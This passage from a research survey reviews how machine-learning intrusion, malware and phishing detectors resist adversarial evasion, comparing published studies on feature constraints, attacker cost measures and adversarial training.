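A network flow must also obey the rules of its protocol. TCP and UDP are two standard protocols for sending data, and only TCP packets carry TCP's control flags, so a UDP flow with those flags is impossible. Some features are largely outside the attacker's control. *A Novel Perturb-ability Score* (2024) grades features by how easily an attacker can change them in real traffic. The longest gap between packets sent by the attacker is easy to change, while the destination address is very hard to change.

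Researchers often ignore these rules. Rosenberg and colleagues estimated in 2021 that fewer than 10% of published attacks on intrusion detectors and industrial control systems had produced real traffic or signals. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Raj, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example. It reports attacks on three detectors trained and tested on 1.2 million flows. The most accurate was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Its accuracy fell from 99.98% to 26.8% under changes of 0.01 standard deviations per feature, while a neural network's fell only from 99.1% to 95.5%.

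Raj and colleagues say that an attacker could plausibly make changes of this size. But in their list of limitations they concede that all their gradient attacks "will still result in broken network packet samples". This is easy to believe, because the attacks shift all 30 features separately, including the protocol. The protocol is coded as a whole number, so a small shift produces one that does not exist. The experiment shows that the forest's decisions can depend on tiny differences in its input, but not that an attacker could get real traffic past it.

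However, attacks on real traffic are possible. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) cites one by Tan and colleagues that modifies only outgoing packets as the attacker sends them. It evades most of the classifiers tested at least 64.2% of the time.

### Do the constraints protect a detector?

Security classifiers may be safer than image classifiers if most altered feature vectors are impossible. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) tested this on network flows and phishing pages. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues learned the rules from data by starting with every possible rule of a certain form and deleting each one that any real example broke. This left 1,995 rules for the phishing pages and 5,330 for the flows, including one that a rejected TCP connection carries no data.

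When PGD ran for more than ten steps, at least 60% of its adversarial examples on each dataset broke the rules, and the highest figure was 82%. Sheatsley and colleagues then tried to repair the invalid examples by changing up to a fifth of their features. Many of the repaired examples no longer fooled the classifier, and some examples could not be repaired. On the phishing pages, enforcing the rules restored up to 34% of accuracy.

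Part of this protection may come from rules that are too strict. Rules learned from the training data also rejected 1.7% of genuine flows in the test data, presumably because the training data contained nothing like them. Sheatsley and colleagues reduced this problem by using the most permissive rules their method could learn. They also counted an example as correctly classified whenever they could not repair it, which is reasonable only if the real system would reject such an input or the attacker could not create it.

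In *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025) got similar results with seven attacks on a version of the same flow data. Up to 80.3% of the adversarial examples were invalid, and discarding those reduced the severity of most attacks by 52% to 99.8%. Their filter checks that the protocol, service and flags are compatible and that yes-or-no features are 0 or 1. It does not check that rates agree with counts, so some surviving examples could still be impossible.

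These results reflect the choice of attack more than the limits of a determined attacker. PGD changes every feature at once, so it is likely to break rules. Sheatsley and colleagues designed an alternative that changes only the most influential feature at each step. After ten steps, at most 10% of its examples were invalid, against nearly 60% for PGD, and they could repair almost all of the invalid ones. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) had already described attacks that obey the rules of network traffic. The examples these attacks produced also fooled classifiers they were not designed for, with success rates of up to 93% for one attack and 100% for another.

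The constraints therefore make an attack harder to find, but they are not a reliable defence. Sheatsley and colleagues compare the valid inputs around some flows to archipelagos, small islands separated by impossible values. An attack that moves in small steps can get stuck on one island, but a transformation such as packing may jump to another.

### Comparing the two domains directly

Few experiments run the same attack on both network flows and images. elShehaby and Matrawy (2025), in *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks*, trained neural networks with one to five hidden layers on network flows and on handwritten digits, then attacked the networks with the one-step gradient method. The table gives the share of malicious flows detected and the share of digits labelled correctly, before the attack and after it, with the perturbation limited to 0.1.

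| Hidden layers | Flows, before | Flows, attacked | Digits, before | Digits, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0% | 70.0% | 88.3% | 35.3% |
| 2 | 100.0% | 53.3% | 88.9% | 42.5% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 28.5% | 87.4% | 47.9% |
| 4 | 100.0% | 32.5% | 90.7% | 50.1% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 0.0% | 89.5% | 45.1% |

Adding layers made the flow detectors much easier to fool, but the deeper digit classifiers did somewhat better than the shallowest one. The five-layer flow detector missed every attack and still scored 80% accuracy, because about four in five test flows were benign. elShehaby and Matrawy attribute the difference to the number of inputs, which is 78 features for a flow and 784 pixels for a digit. Even a simple digit classifier therefore gives an attacker many values to change, whereas a simple flow detector gives an attacker little scope until extra layers make it more sensitive.

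The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of the number of inputs, because the flow detectors and digit classifiers differ in other ways. The flow detectors choose between two classes and the digit classifiers between ten. A change of 0.1 is a tenth of a standard deviation for most flow features but a change in brightness for a pixel, so the two are not comparable. The digit classifiers were also less accurate to begin with than simple networks usually are, which label more than 97% of these digits correctly.

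elShehaby and Matrawy altered only the features, without producing any traffic. They argue that this also tests resistance to real attacks, because every change to real traffic eventually becomes a change to the features. That would be true if the test covered every change that real traffic can cause. But an attacker who delays or pads packets may move some features by far more than 0.1, so even a detector that passed this test could fail against real traffic.

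## Why is there no agreed measure of robustness in cyber security?

Vision researchers can compare two classifiers by attacking both within the same norm limit, such as 8/255. Security researchers share no such limit, because an attacker can change most of a program's bytes and still have working malware. Rosenberg and colleagues thought this made attack-agnostic defences harder to build in security than elsewhere. Their argument has six steps:

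1. Vision researchers measure robustness by the smallest change that fools a classifier. CLEVER, for example, estimates a lower bound on it.
2. In security, a larger change, such as a larger number of added strings, is not necessarily easier to notice.
3. Some features are much harder to change than others, so a good measure has to include difficulty as well as size.
4. No numerical scale of difficulty exists, and researchers have to rely on experts' opinions.
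5. Nobody can therefore say which of two security classifiers is more robust to attacks in general.
6. This makes defences against all attacks harder to build in security than in other fields.

Most vision papers now report accuracy against changes up to a fixed size instead of the smallest change that succeeds. Both measures treat a larger change as a stronger attack, so vision still differs from security in this respect. The claim that security has no scale of difficulty is now harder to defend, because several groups have published such scales, though people still choose the numbers. The weakest step in the argument is the last one, that defences are harder to build without an agreed measure, because a defender may be able to build a defence without being able to score it.

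### Two invented detectors

Suppose that malware evades detector A only after its author removes three imported functions, at a cost of 40 each, and evades detector B only after the author appends 500 text strings, at a cost of 0.01 each (these numbers are invented). If we count changes, B looks far more robust, because it withstands 499 of them and A withstands only two. But evading A costs 120 in total and evading B costs 5, so an attacker with a budget of 50 can evade B but not A.

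The result depends on the attacker. A criminal who rents malware may lack the source code needed to remove an import, but the programmer who wrote the malware might be able to remove one at a cost of 1. Evading A would then cost 3, compared with 5 for B. The two detectors cost the same to evade when removing an import costs about 1.67.

### Counting changes, growth and queries

A computer can count the simplest measures, so nobody has to judge difficulty. Someone still has to set the limit for each measure, and attackers can get around all of them.

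| Measure | What it captures | Who sets the limit | How an attacker gets round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features changed | How many of the detector's inputs differ | The researcher | Makes many cheap changes |
| Edit distance | How many single bytes the attacker inserts, deletes or replaces | The researcher, or whoever proves a guarantee | Appends a large block or packs the file |
| File growth | How much material the attacker adds | The researcher, or a scanner with a maximum file size | Edits bytes in place, or packs the file to make it smaller |
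| Queries | How often the attacker has to consult the detector | The operator, who can restrict access | Prepares the attack on a surrogate |

Researchers still measure robustness by counting changed features. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025), for instance, looks for the fewest feature changes that fool a malware detector. This measure gives removing an import the same weight as adding a string.

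*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) explains why counting an attacker's changes suits images and sentences better than malware. People judge what a picture shows and would notice extreme changes to it, but malware is malicious because of what it does, whether its author has changed 10 bytes or 1,000.

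Counting the bytes an attacker changes can still be informative, as an attack on Magika showed. Gmail uses this neural network to identify the type of an attached file and send it to the right specialised scanner. If Magika misidentifies a PDF as a Windows program, the PDF goes to a scanner that isn't designed to check PDFs. Magika reads at most 1,536 bytes of each file, and changing 13 bytes was enough to make it misidentify the file in 90% of cases. With more changes the attack always succeeded, so the success rate alone would have shown only that Magika was vulnerable. The number of bytes changed also showed how little effort the attack took.

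Nasr and colleagues also used the byte count to compare defences. With their own defence in place, a well-equipped attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. Part of this improvement may come from the attacker knowing less, because the attacker in the first attack knew Magika's exact parameters, whereas Nasr and colleagues assumed when testing defences that the defender could keep some secrets.

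Counting queries to Gmail would have been a misleading measure of robustness, because Google had published the same version of Magika that Gmail was using. An attacker could prepare the altered file on their own computer and hardly needed to query Gmail.

### Experts' ratings

As an example of a measure based on expert opinion, Rosenberg and colleagues cite a score from Katzir and Elovici's *Quantifying the resilience of machine learning classifiers used for cyber security* (2018), intended to compare how well different detectors resist manipulation. Katzir and Elovici assigned each feature a manipulation cost and gave the attacker a budget. They also used these costs to choose features. One of their two methods keeps only features that an attacker cannot realistically change, and the other lets the defender trade accuracy for resilience. They tested the approach on a detector that monitors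 running programs.

A newer scale covers network traffic. *A Novel Perturb-ability Score*, by elShehaby and Matrawy, gives each feature a score from 0 (extremely hard to change) to 1 (easy). The score is the geometric mean of five parts, that is, the fifth root of their product. Three of the parts work as follows:

- The first is 0 for protocols, addresses, port numbers and similar fields, and 1 for everything else. A zero here makes the whole score zero.
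- The second depends on how many values the feature can take. It is 0.5 for a yes-or-no feature and rises to 1 at 255 values, about as many as a pixel has.
- The third falls as more features are correlated with this one. It is 1 with no correlated features, 0.75 with one and 0.625 with two, and never drops below 0.5.

These numbers depend on judgement. A yes-or-no feature that gets full marks on the other four parts scores 0.87 because elShehaby and Matrawy set the lowest value of the second part at 0.5. If they had set it at 0.1, the feature would score 0.63. They suggest that practitioners adjust some of the thresholds for their own systems.

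The ratings also depend on the kind of attack. Changing the destination address would ruin an attack on a particular victim, so the address scores zero. But malware that sends stolen data to its author's server can switch to a server with a different address. Each score also covers only one feature, so it does not measure how much effort it takes to evade a whole detector.

### Prices that depend on direction

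An attacker can often change a feature's value more easily in one direction than the other. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) built this difference into the training of a detector for spam links on Twitter. It rated the cost of increasing and of decreasing each of 25 features separately, as negligible, low, medium or high. For example, sending fewer tweets has a negligible cost, but sending many more has a medium cost because it makes the account look suspicious.

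Their detector consists of decision trees, which sort inputs by comparing one feature at a time with a threshold. During training, the attacker may change each feature within a limit that depends on the cost of changing it. In one version, the limit was 12% of the feature's range for negligible cost, 6% for low, 3% for medium and zero for high. The algorithm then searches for thresholds that still separate spam from harmless links after the most damaging changes.

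To test the result, Chen and colleagues used a solver that finds the lowest-cost change that fools a set of trees. This avoids a problem with tests in vision, where a defence may look robust only because the attack was weak. But the result is only as reliable as the costs assigned to the features, so they tried several scales. On scale 1, moving a feature across its full range costs 1, 2 or 4 in the three lower-cost classes, and the attacker cannot change high-cost features at all. On scale 2, the costs for the four classes are 1, 2, 3 and 3.

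The table shows the average cost of evading five detectors. M1, M2 and M7 are the paper's own, trained with different allowances for each class. The last row shows a detector trained with an older method that lets every feature change by up to 10% of its range.

| Detector | False-positive rate | Evasion cost, scale 1 | Evasion cost, scale 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.89% | 0.010 | 0.009 |
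| M1 | 2.05% | 0.099 | 0.051 |
| M2 | 4.09% | 0.106 | 0.078 |
| M7 | 4.91% | 0.080 | 0.072 |
| Norm limit of 0.1 | 11.96% | 0.156 | 0.133 |

M1 is harder to evade than M7 on scale 1 but easier on scale 2. The scales differ only in the values they give the medium and high classes, and two experts could reasonably disagree about those values. Nobody can say which detector is more robust until the values are agreed.

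Chen and colleagues' main result is that M2's evasion cost is 10.6 times that of the ordinary detector. The multiple is large because the ordinary detector was fragile. M2's cost of 0.106 still corresponds to moving one negligible-cost feature by about a tenth of its range. The norm-trained detector in the last row had the highest evasion cost on both scales, although its designers had ignored cost. Its false-positive rate of nearly 12% would make it useless in practice, which is a good reason not to rank detectors by evasion cost alone.

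### Counting in money

A price in money has a clearer meaning than a class such as "medium". Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, used prices of this kind for fraud detection and similar tasks. They also considered what the attacker stands to gain, because a criminal will spend more to get a large fraudulent payment through than a small one. The utility of an altered input x* made from x is

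$$u(x^*) = g(x^*) - c(x, x^*),$$

where g is the gain if the attack succeeds and c the cost of the changes. The attacker goes ahead only if the utility reaches some minimum profit τ. Suppose that the changes cost $300. Using them on a payment of $200 loses $100, and using them on a payment of $2,000 earns $1,700. A measure that counts successful attacks treats the two payments as equal.

Attackers presumably know their own costs, but defenders have to estimate them. Kireev and colleagues point out that defenders don't need exact figures, because a detector that resists an attacker with the lowest plausible costs also resists one with higher costs. This is a good answer to the objection that the true costs are unknown, as long as the estimate isn't so low that no useful detector could resist such an attacker.

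A defence can fail if the defender underestimates the attacker's budget. When Kireev and colleagues trained a detector for an attacker with a budget of 10 and then gave the attacker 1,000, the attacker made a high profit. Assuming the wrong goal also did harm. On data about home loans, attackers who wanted a minimum profit in some cases earned more against classifiers trained to resist fixed-budget attackers than against an undefended classifier. Training against profit-seeking attackers worked better when the defender did not know which kind of attacker to expect.

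### Counting in time

For phishing, time may matter more than money. Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026) cite evidence in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* that half of phishing campaigns last less than 21 hours. They therefore base the cost of each change on how long it takes. A change the attacker can make within a day has a cost of one unit, and one that takes several weeks, such as building up a website's traffic, has a cost of four.

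Each of their 30 features has the value −1 (suspicious), 0 (neutral) or 1 (legitimate), and the attacker can only move features upwards. The minimal evasion cost of a page x is

$$\mathrm{MEC}(x) = \min\{\,C(x \to x') : f(x') = \text{legitimate}\,\},$$

where C adds up the prices of all the changes. The survival rate S(B) is the share of detected pages whose minimal evasion cost is greater than B. It shows how a detector does against attackers with any budget, so nobody has to pick a single limit.

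Allagan and colleagues tested four kinds of classifier, with accuracies from 92.7% to 96.5%. The median evasion cost was 2 for all of them, equivalent to changing one superficial feature from suspicious to legitimate. About a quarter of pages were still detected when the attacker had a budget of 2, and almost none were at a budget of 4. More than 80% of the changes involved three features: where the page's links lead, its security certificate, and where its forms send data.

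They explain the matching medians with a bound. If at least half of the detected pages can evade a classifier through one change at the lowest cost, the median evasion cost cannot exceed that cost, however sophisticated the classifier is. This is true almost by definition, but it doesn't quite explain the result, because fewer than half of the pages could evade the classifiers at the lowest cost of 1. Using whole-number costs probably helped to hide small differences between the classifiers.

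The weights assigned to changes affect the score more than they affect which features come out weakest. Doubling the weight of superficial changes doubled the median score to 4, but the same three features remained the weak points. Varying every weight at random by up to 20% left the median at 2. This suggests that a defender can use rough weights to decide what to fix, even if the score means little.

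Allagan and colleagues also limited how many times the attacker could query the classifier. With 50 queries, the share of pages that survived an attack with a budget of 2 was up to 8 percentage points higher than against an attacker who always found the route that used the least budget. With 500 queries, the difference almost disappeared.

The dataset dates from 2015, and the attackers could not add harmless-looking material to a page, so real attacks may take less effort. A more general problem affects estimates in both time and money. Kireev and colleagues and Allagan and colleagues add up a separate amount for each feature, but one action can change many features at once. A phisher who breaks into an old, popular website gets its age, traffic and reputation together. Packing malware also changes many features at once, and a script that appends 500 strings can append 50,000 with almost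 no extra effort. Adding up separate amounts then overstates the effort an attack takes, which is dangerous for a defender who needs a low estimate.

### Choosing between detectors

The attack success rate seems to avoid the question of cost, but it is a flawed way to compare detectors. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) points out that it counts only the malware that a detector caught before the attack, and that different detectors catch different malware.

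Attack success rate can favour a detector that misses more malware, because it counts only the files that the detector caught before the attack. If one detector catches 900 of 1,000 malicious files and still catches 450 after the attacker alters them, the attack success rate is 50%. If another catches only the 500 most obvious files and still catches 300 after the attack, its rate is a better 40%, but the second detector misses 150 more files under attack. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* therefore compares detectors only on malware that all of them catch at the same false-positive rate. Allagan and colleagues did much the same with 300 phishing pages. This makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out the malware hardest to detect, so all the detectors may look more robust than they are.

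A defender can sometimes choose between detectors without knowing exactly how much effort each change takes an attacker. In the invented example, detector A is better whenever removing an import takes more than 1.67 units of effort. An expert who cannot say whether the true figure is 20 or 60 can still be confident that it is above 1.67.

### Building a defence without a measure

The last step in the survey's argument holds only if designers need a general measure of robustness to build a defence, not just to compare detectors. Several designers have managed without one. In 2019, Rosenberg and colleagues themselves built sequence squeezing and three other attack-agnostic defences, and judged each by how much altered malware it caught. Nasr and colleagues improved Magika while admitting that the number of changed bytes was not an ideal measure, and Gmail now uses their defence.

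Adversarial training does not need a measure of robustness either, only a set of allowed changes and a fast way to search that set for the most damaging one. A norm limit provides both for images. Kireev and colleagues' own attack on fraud detectors needed thousands of queries to the classifier for each altered input, which was too slow for training. They therefore replaced the real set of changes an attacker could afford with a larger, smoother one that PGD could search. Even a perfect scale of difficulty would not have made the original set faster to search.

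The crudest defence needs only a list of the features that an attacker can change. Kireev and colleagues hid these features from the classifier, so changing them cannot affect its output, however much the attacker spends. Accuracy fell from 77.5% to 77.3% for detecting Twitter bots, from 75.5% to 68.5% for payment fraud, and from 68.0% to 55.6% for home loans, where guessing would get about 50%. The loss of accuracy depends on how informative the remaining features are.

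Gimenez and colleagues went further and defined robustness without any distance or price. Let M be the capability set, the list of transformations available to the attacker, and write P ⪯ P′ if the attacker can turn program P into P′ using transformations from M. A detector with score f, features φ and threshold τ is robust if, whenever P ⪯ P′,

$$f(\varphi(P)) \ge \tau \;\Rightarrow\; f(\varphi(P')) \ge \tau.$$

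A detector meets this definition if no sequence of allowed transformations, however long, can turn a detected program into an undetected one. The effort the transformations take doesn't matter. The list of allowed transformations must be complete, because the definition doesn't cover an attacker who uses one that isn't on it. A detector that flags every file also meets the definition, so a designer still has to measure false positives.

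This kind of robustness cannot rank every pair of detectors. If detector A ignores text strings and detector B ignores imports, A resists an attacker who can only append text, and B resists one who can only remove imports. A defender choosing between them must decide which attacker is more likely, for example by estimating how much effort each change would take.

A shared measure is most useful for exposing defences that don't work. Athalye and colleagues could refute published defences in vision because the designers had stated a norm limit and the attacks succeeded within it. Without a stated limit, a designer can always object that the attacker changed too much, as Xu and colleagues did when an attack broke feature squeezing. Security designers would make the same kind of refutation possible if they published a set of attacker capabilities precise enough for others to attack the defence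 within it.

But an agreed measure does not guarantee good tests. Vision researchers already had norm limits when they published the defences that relied on gradient masking. *Beyond Robustness* (2021) criticises the usual measure of robustness for classifiers that face evasion attacks. It proposes a stricter one, resilience, which draws on an analysis of the classifier that doesn't depend on a particular test set. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (2024) identifies four common misconceptions in how researchers evaluate adversarial training. It also finds that the benefit depends heavily on the classifier's design and features, so a good score for one detector may be weak evidence that another trained in the same way is robust.

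Vision researchers have a standard test for attacks within a few norm limits, which lets them compare results across papers. Security researchers have no such test, which makes it harder for them to tell whether a new defence is an improvement. Neither field has an agreed measure of resistance to *all* attacks. Vision lacks one because the sizes of fog and warping, for instance, have no common unit.

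## Does training a detector against one attack protect it against others?

An adversarially trained detector will still face attackers who work differently from the ones it trained on. Some differ only in how they search the same set of changes, while others can make changes that the defender left out of training.

In an early experiment, described in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification*, Podschwadt and Takabi (2019) trained a neural network to recognise Android malware in a collection of 398 apps. They hardened it by training it on examples from one gradient attack, then tested it against twelve attacks. The success rate fell from 100% to 7.8% for the attack used in training, and from 100% to 27.5% for an unseen attack that adds one well-chosen feature at a time. But two attacks that only remove features still succeeded every time.

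Removing features from working malware takes a lot of effort, and Podschwadt and Takabi included attacks that do this only for completeness. An attack that alternately removed and added features succeeded 25.5% of the time. This low rate is odd, because an attacker who can do both has every option available to one who can only remove features. The combined attack must have searched badly, so its low success rate is not evidence of a strong defence. The test set also had only about 50 malicious apps.

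### A different search through the same changes

McFadden and colleagues ran a much larger test with REPLICANT, the attack program they had trained to evade Android detectors. To harden a detector, they gave REPLICANT access to its scores and repeated the following steps 15 times:

1. Train a new copy of REPLICANT against the current detector. By trial and error, it learns which pieces of code from benign apps to add to a malicious one, with a reward whenever the detector's score falls.
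2. Collect all the different adversarial examples that it produces while learning, not just those it produces once it has finished.
3. Add these examples to the detector's training data and retrain the detector.

REPLICANT found few new examples after the fifth round unless it trained for longer, so McFadden and colleagues doubled its training every five rounds.

For comparison, they also hardened detectors with the attack that Pierazzi and colleagues had used on Drebin. This greedy attack always picks the piece of code that lowers the score most. The two attacks differed only in how they chose from the same 3,143 pieces of code. The detectors trained on apps from 2021 or 2022, and the attackers altered malware from the following two years. The table shows the attack success rates after 15 rounds, averaged over ten repetitions.

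| Detector | Trained on REPLICANT, attacked by REPLICANT | Trained on REPLICANT, attacked by greedy | Trained on greedy, attacked by REPLICANT | Trained on greedy, attacked by greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 9.8% | 10.1% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Sec-SVM (linear, evenly spread weights) | 8.9% | 9.3% | 48.4% | 49.3% |
| Random forest | 1.9% | 3.7% | 77.4% | 7.8% |
| DeepDrebin (neural network) | 7.2% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 13.6% |
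| RAMDA (neural network) | 16.0% | 14.0% | 86.9% | 19.6% |
| HCC (neural network) | 18.2% | 51.2% | 25.7% | 46.6% |
| DRMD (neural network) | 7.6% | 8.8% | 86.4% | 12.2% |
| Average | 9.9% | 16.3% | 62.4% | 35.6% |

Training on REPLICANT's examples protected most detectors almost as well against the greedy attack as against REPLICANT itself, but the greedy attack still evaded HCC about half the time. Training on the greedy attack's examples gave much less protection against REPLICANT. The random forest, for example, became resistant to the greedy attack, but REPLICANT still evaded it 77.4% of the time.

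McFadden and colleagues attribute the difference to how varied each attack's examples are. Given the same app and the same detector, the greedy attack always makes the same choices, so each round of training covers only a few pieces of code. Suppose that a popular website's address lowers the score most. The greedy attack adds it to app after app until retraining stops it from working, then moves on to the next most useful feature. After 15 rounds, hundreds of other harmless features may still lower the score, which might explain why the linear detector ended up no safer from the greedy attack. REPLICANT chooses partly at random while it learns, so its examples cover many more combinations.

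Hardening initially made the detectors worse at classifying unaltered apps. McFadden and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are genuine, and is 100 for a perfect detector. In the first month after training, the average F1 score was 80.4 without hardening, 77.3 after training on the greedy attack and 74.8 after training on REPLICANT. Over three years, though, the detectors trained on REPLICANT averaged 29.5, slightly better than the unhardened detectors' 26.7. Both averages are low because malware and benign apps changed a lot in that time.

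### New capabilities

These results cover attackers who use the same pieces of code as the defender. To test what happens when attackers find new ones, McFadden and colleagues withheld half of the capability set from training, then gave attackers access to that half in five equal steps. They call this growth in the attacker's options "capability drift".

When the attacker and defender had the same half of the set, REPLICANT succeeded with 8.7% of malware against detectors hardened with its own examples, and with 49.5% against detectors hardened with the greedy attack. When REPLICANT had the full set, those rates rose to 91.3% and 96.1%. Training on REPLICANT's more varied examples therefore gave better protection in both cases, but its advantage shrank from about 41 percentage points to about 5.

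Like the earlier ones, the new capabilities were pieces of code from benign apps, and the attacker inserted them in the same way. A detector that had learned that added code doesn't make malware harmless would have resisted them. The hardened detectors seem instead to have learned to treat particular additions as suspicious.

Real attackers may not suddenly double their options, so 91.3% is probably too pessimistic for the first weeks after a detector is trained. But attackers can take code from a huge number of benign apps. Defenders can also train on new pieces of this code, if they find out about them. McFadden and colleagues conclude that adversarial training has to continue for as long as the detector is in use.

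### New malware and old attackers

A detector also has to keep up with drift in ordinary malware and benign apps. A common approach is active learning, where experts label the new apps the detector is least sure about and the detector retrains on them. McFadden and colleagues used 400 such apps a month and compared five ways of maintaining a detector over three years. The last, robust active learning, also includes one round of REPLICANT's attacks on the newly collected malware in each monthly update.

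| Maintenance | Average F1 score | Attack success, full access to the detector | Attack success, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Active learning | 49.8 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Adversarial training at the start | 29.5 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial training, then active learning | 47.9 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Robust active learning | 49.0 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

A detector that was trained on attacks at the start and then given only ordinary updates gradually lost its hardening, until about a fifth of attacks succeeded against it. Adding new adversarial examples every month prevented this, with almost no loss in F1 score.

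However, McFadden and colleagues used fixed attackers in this test, training them once in the detector's original training period and not letting them learn from its later versions. The fixed attacker with full access succeeded only 0.1% of the time against hardened detectors, compared with 9.9% for attackers trained afresh against them. The two figures cover different periods, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. The drift test is therefore good evidence that a detector can keep its resistance to an old attacker while it learns about new malware, but weak evidence about an attacker who also keeps learning.

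### Altered numbers and altered programs

Training a detector on real altered programs is slow, so it would be convenient to train it on altered feature values instead, as is done with image classifiers. In 2023, Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether such unrealistic examples could protect against realistic attacks. According to McFadden and colleagues, Lucas and colleagues also studied adversarial training for detectors that read raw bytes, using both examples that satisfied the constraints on real programs and examples that did not.

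In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino tested both kinds of training on the same detector. It converts each Windows program into an image and classifies the image with a network pretrained on photographs. Each month it adapts to 500 newly labelled files. One attack, PGD, could shift every pixel of the image by up to 2/255 or 8/255. The other, MalGuise, alters the program itself. It redirects function calls through new code at the end of the file, which surrounds the original call with harmless instructions. The program still works and grows by at most 5%.

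The table gives averages over five months of malware from 2024 and three false-positive rates between 0.5% and 2%. For PGD training, it shows the version that resisted PGD best.

| Training | PGD success at 8/255 | MalGuise success | Detection of unaltered malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| PGD at 2/255 | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| PGD at 8/255 | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
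| MalGuise, recent malware only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| MalGuise, older and recent malware | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

Each kind of training helped against the attack it used. Training on altered programs left the detector completely vulnerable to PGD, and training on PGD did not consistently help against altered programs. Even within PGD, training at the smaller limit gave little protection at the larger one, much as Hou and Liu found for image classifiers.

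PGD's 100% success rate overstates the practical threat. Images of this kind usually take each pixel's brightness from the program's bytes, so shifting nearly every pixel slightly would alter instructions throughout the file, and the result would be very unlikely to run. PGD also succeeded every time against the detector with no adversarial training, so training on altered programs did not create the weakness. That training taught the detector to resist one kind of change without making it less sensitive to small changes in general. An attacker who finds another way to alter working programs might exploit that sensitivity, but the experiment did not test this.

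PGD training's failure to stop altered programs matters more in practice, because criminals could use those programs. Training at 8/255 also reduced the share of unaltered malware that the detector caught, from 70.3% to 57.5%. But the evidence of this failure is not strong. MalGuise succeeded only 12.9% of the time before PGD training, which left little room for improvement, and the rate varied a lot from month to month. Li, Akil and Bertino suggest that the network responds mainly to broad patterns in the image, whereas MalGuise changes only small parts of it. MalGuise evaded a different detector, MalConv, more than 90% of the time, so repeating the experiment on a detector like MalConv would be a better test of whether PGD training carries over.

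More training on realistic examples was not always better either. When the detector trained on altered versions of older malware as well as recent malware, MalGuise's success rate fell only from 5.1% to 3.2%, while the detection rate fell by more than half. Each monthly update also took 18.4 hours instead of 0.76, with most of that time spent producing the altered programs.

Li, Akil and Bertino propose running two detectors, one trained on PGD examples and one on altered programs, and flagging any file that either detector flags. An attacker would then have to fool both, but the combined system would also raise both detectors' false alarms, which could nearly double the false-positive rate.

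### Training on several attacks

If training protects mainly against the attacks it includes, an obvious response is to include more attacks. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) did this for network intrusion detection, using eight attacks and fifteen types of detector. The attacks altered the features of malicious flows to fool a neural network. The other detectors were then trained on some of these altered flows and tested on others.

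Adversarial training reduced the average attack success rate from 56% to 25%. (The paper's abstract gives the starting rate as 41%.) The benefit varied widely between attacks, even though the detectors had trained on all eight. PGD's success rate fell to 5%, but an attack called ZOO, which estimates the gradient from the classifier's outputs, still succeeded 44% of the time. A version of the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded 39% of the time after adversarial training, compared with 9% against an ensemble of ordinary detectors. PGD succeeded against the same ensemble 98% of the time, so neither defence was better against every attack.

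The best defence in Alatawi's comparison, an ensemble of adversarially trained decision trees, reduced the attacks' average success rate to 3%. This may be partly because the detectors were trained to classify flows as normal, malicious or adversarial. A second classifier identified, with 97% accuracy, which of the eight attacks had produced an altered flow, so the attacks evidently leave recognisable traces. The ensemble could have scored well by learning those traces, which would not help against a new attack that leaves different ones. Alatawi did not test a ninth attack. The altered flows also existed only as feature values, not as real traffic.

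Variety in the training data also seems to matter more than the number of examples for catching malware that its writers have changed in ordinary ways. *Phantomware* (Rullo, 2026) simulated the start of a malware campaign for each of 57 Windows malware families. MalConv, a detector that reads raw bytes, trained on only five files from the family, along with tens of thousands from other families, and was then tested on the family's ten most recent files. It caught all ten in 34 of the families and missed 10.5% of the files overall.

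Rullo then used eleven attacks to produce altered versions of the five known files and retrained MalConv's final layer on those versions. The benefit was unpredictable, as the results for a family called Vflooder show. MalConv originally caught one of the ten new Vflooder files.

| Attack used to make training examples | Examples | New Vflooder files caught |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the file's header | 5 | 10 of 10 |
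| Changing unused bytes between sections | 6 | 10 of 10 |
| Adding bytes from benign files at the end | 36 | 10 of 10 |
| Shifting a section and filling the gap | 49 | 4 of 10 |
| Three less useful attacks combined (including the one above) | 55 | 4 of 10 |

Five examples from one attack helped the detector more than 49 from another. Rullo found that the 49 examples were very similar in the detector's internal representation, so most of them added no new information. This agrees with the explanation for REPLICANT's success, though ten test files per family is a very small sample. The section-shifting attack helped less with Vflooder, but only five examples of it raised the score for another family, Mira, from nine files to ten.

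Rullo's own method, Phantomware, doesn't use attacks at all, which makes it attack-agnostic by Rosenberg and colleagues' definition. It works with the 128 numbers that MalConv computes for each file before making its decision. The method takes these numbers for a benign file, g, and moves them part of the way towards the malware family:

$$\tilde{m} = g + \alpha\,\Delta.$$

Δ is the average difference between the family and the chosen benign files, with more weight on the numbers that separate them best, and α is a random number between 0.1 and 1. MalConv's final layer then trains on 50 such points as if they were malware. The points don't correspond to actual programs, so there is no need to check that a program still works. Preparing them took about six minutes per family, compared with almost eleven hours to run all eleven attacks.

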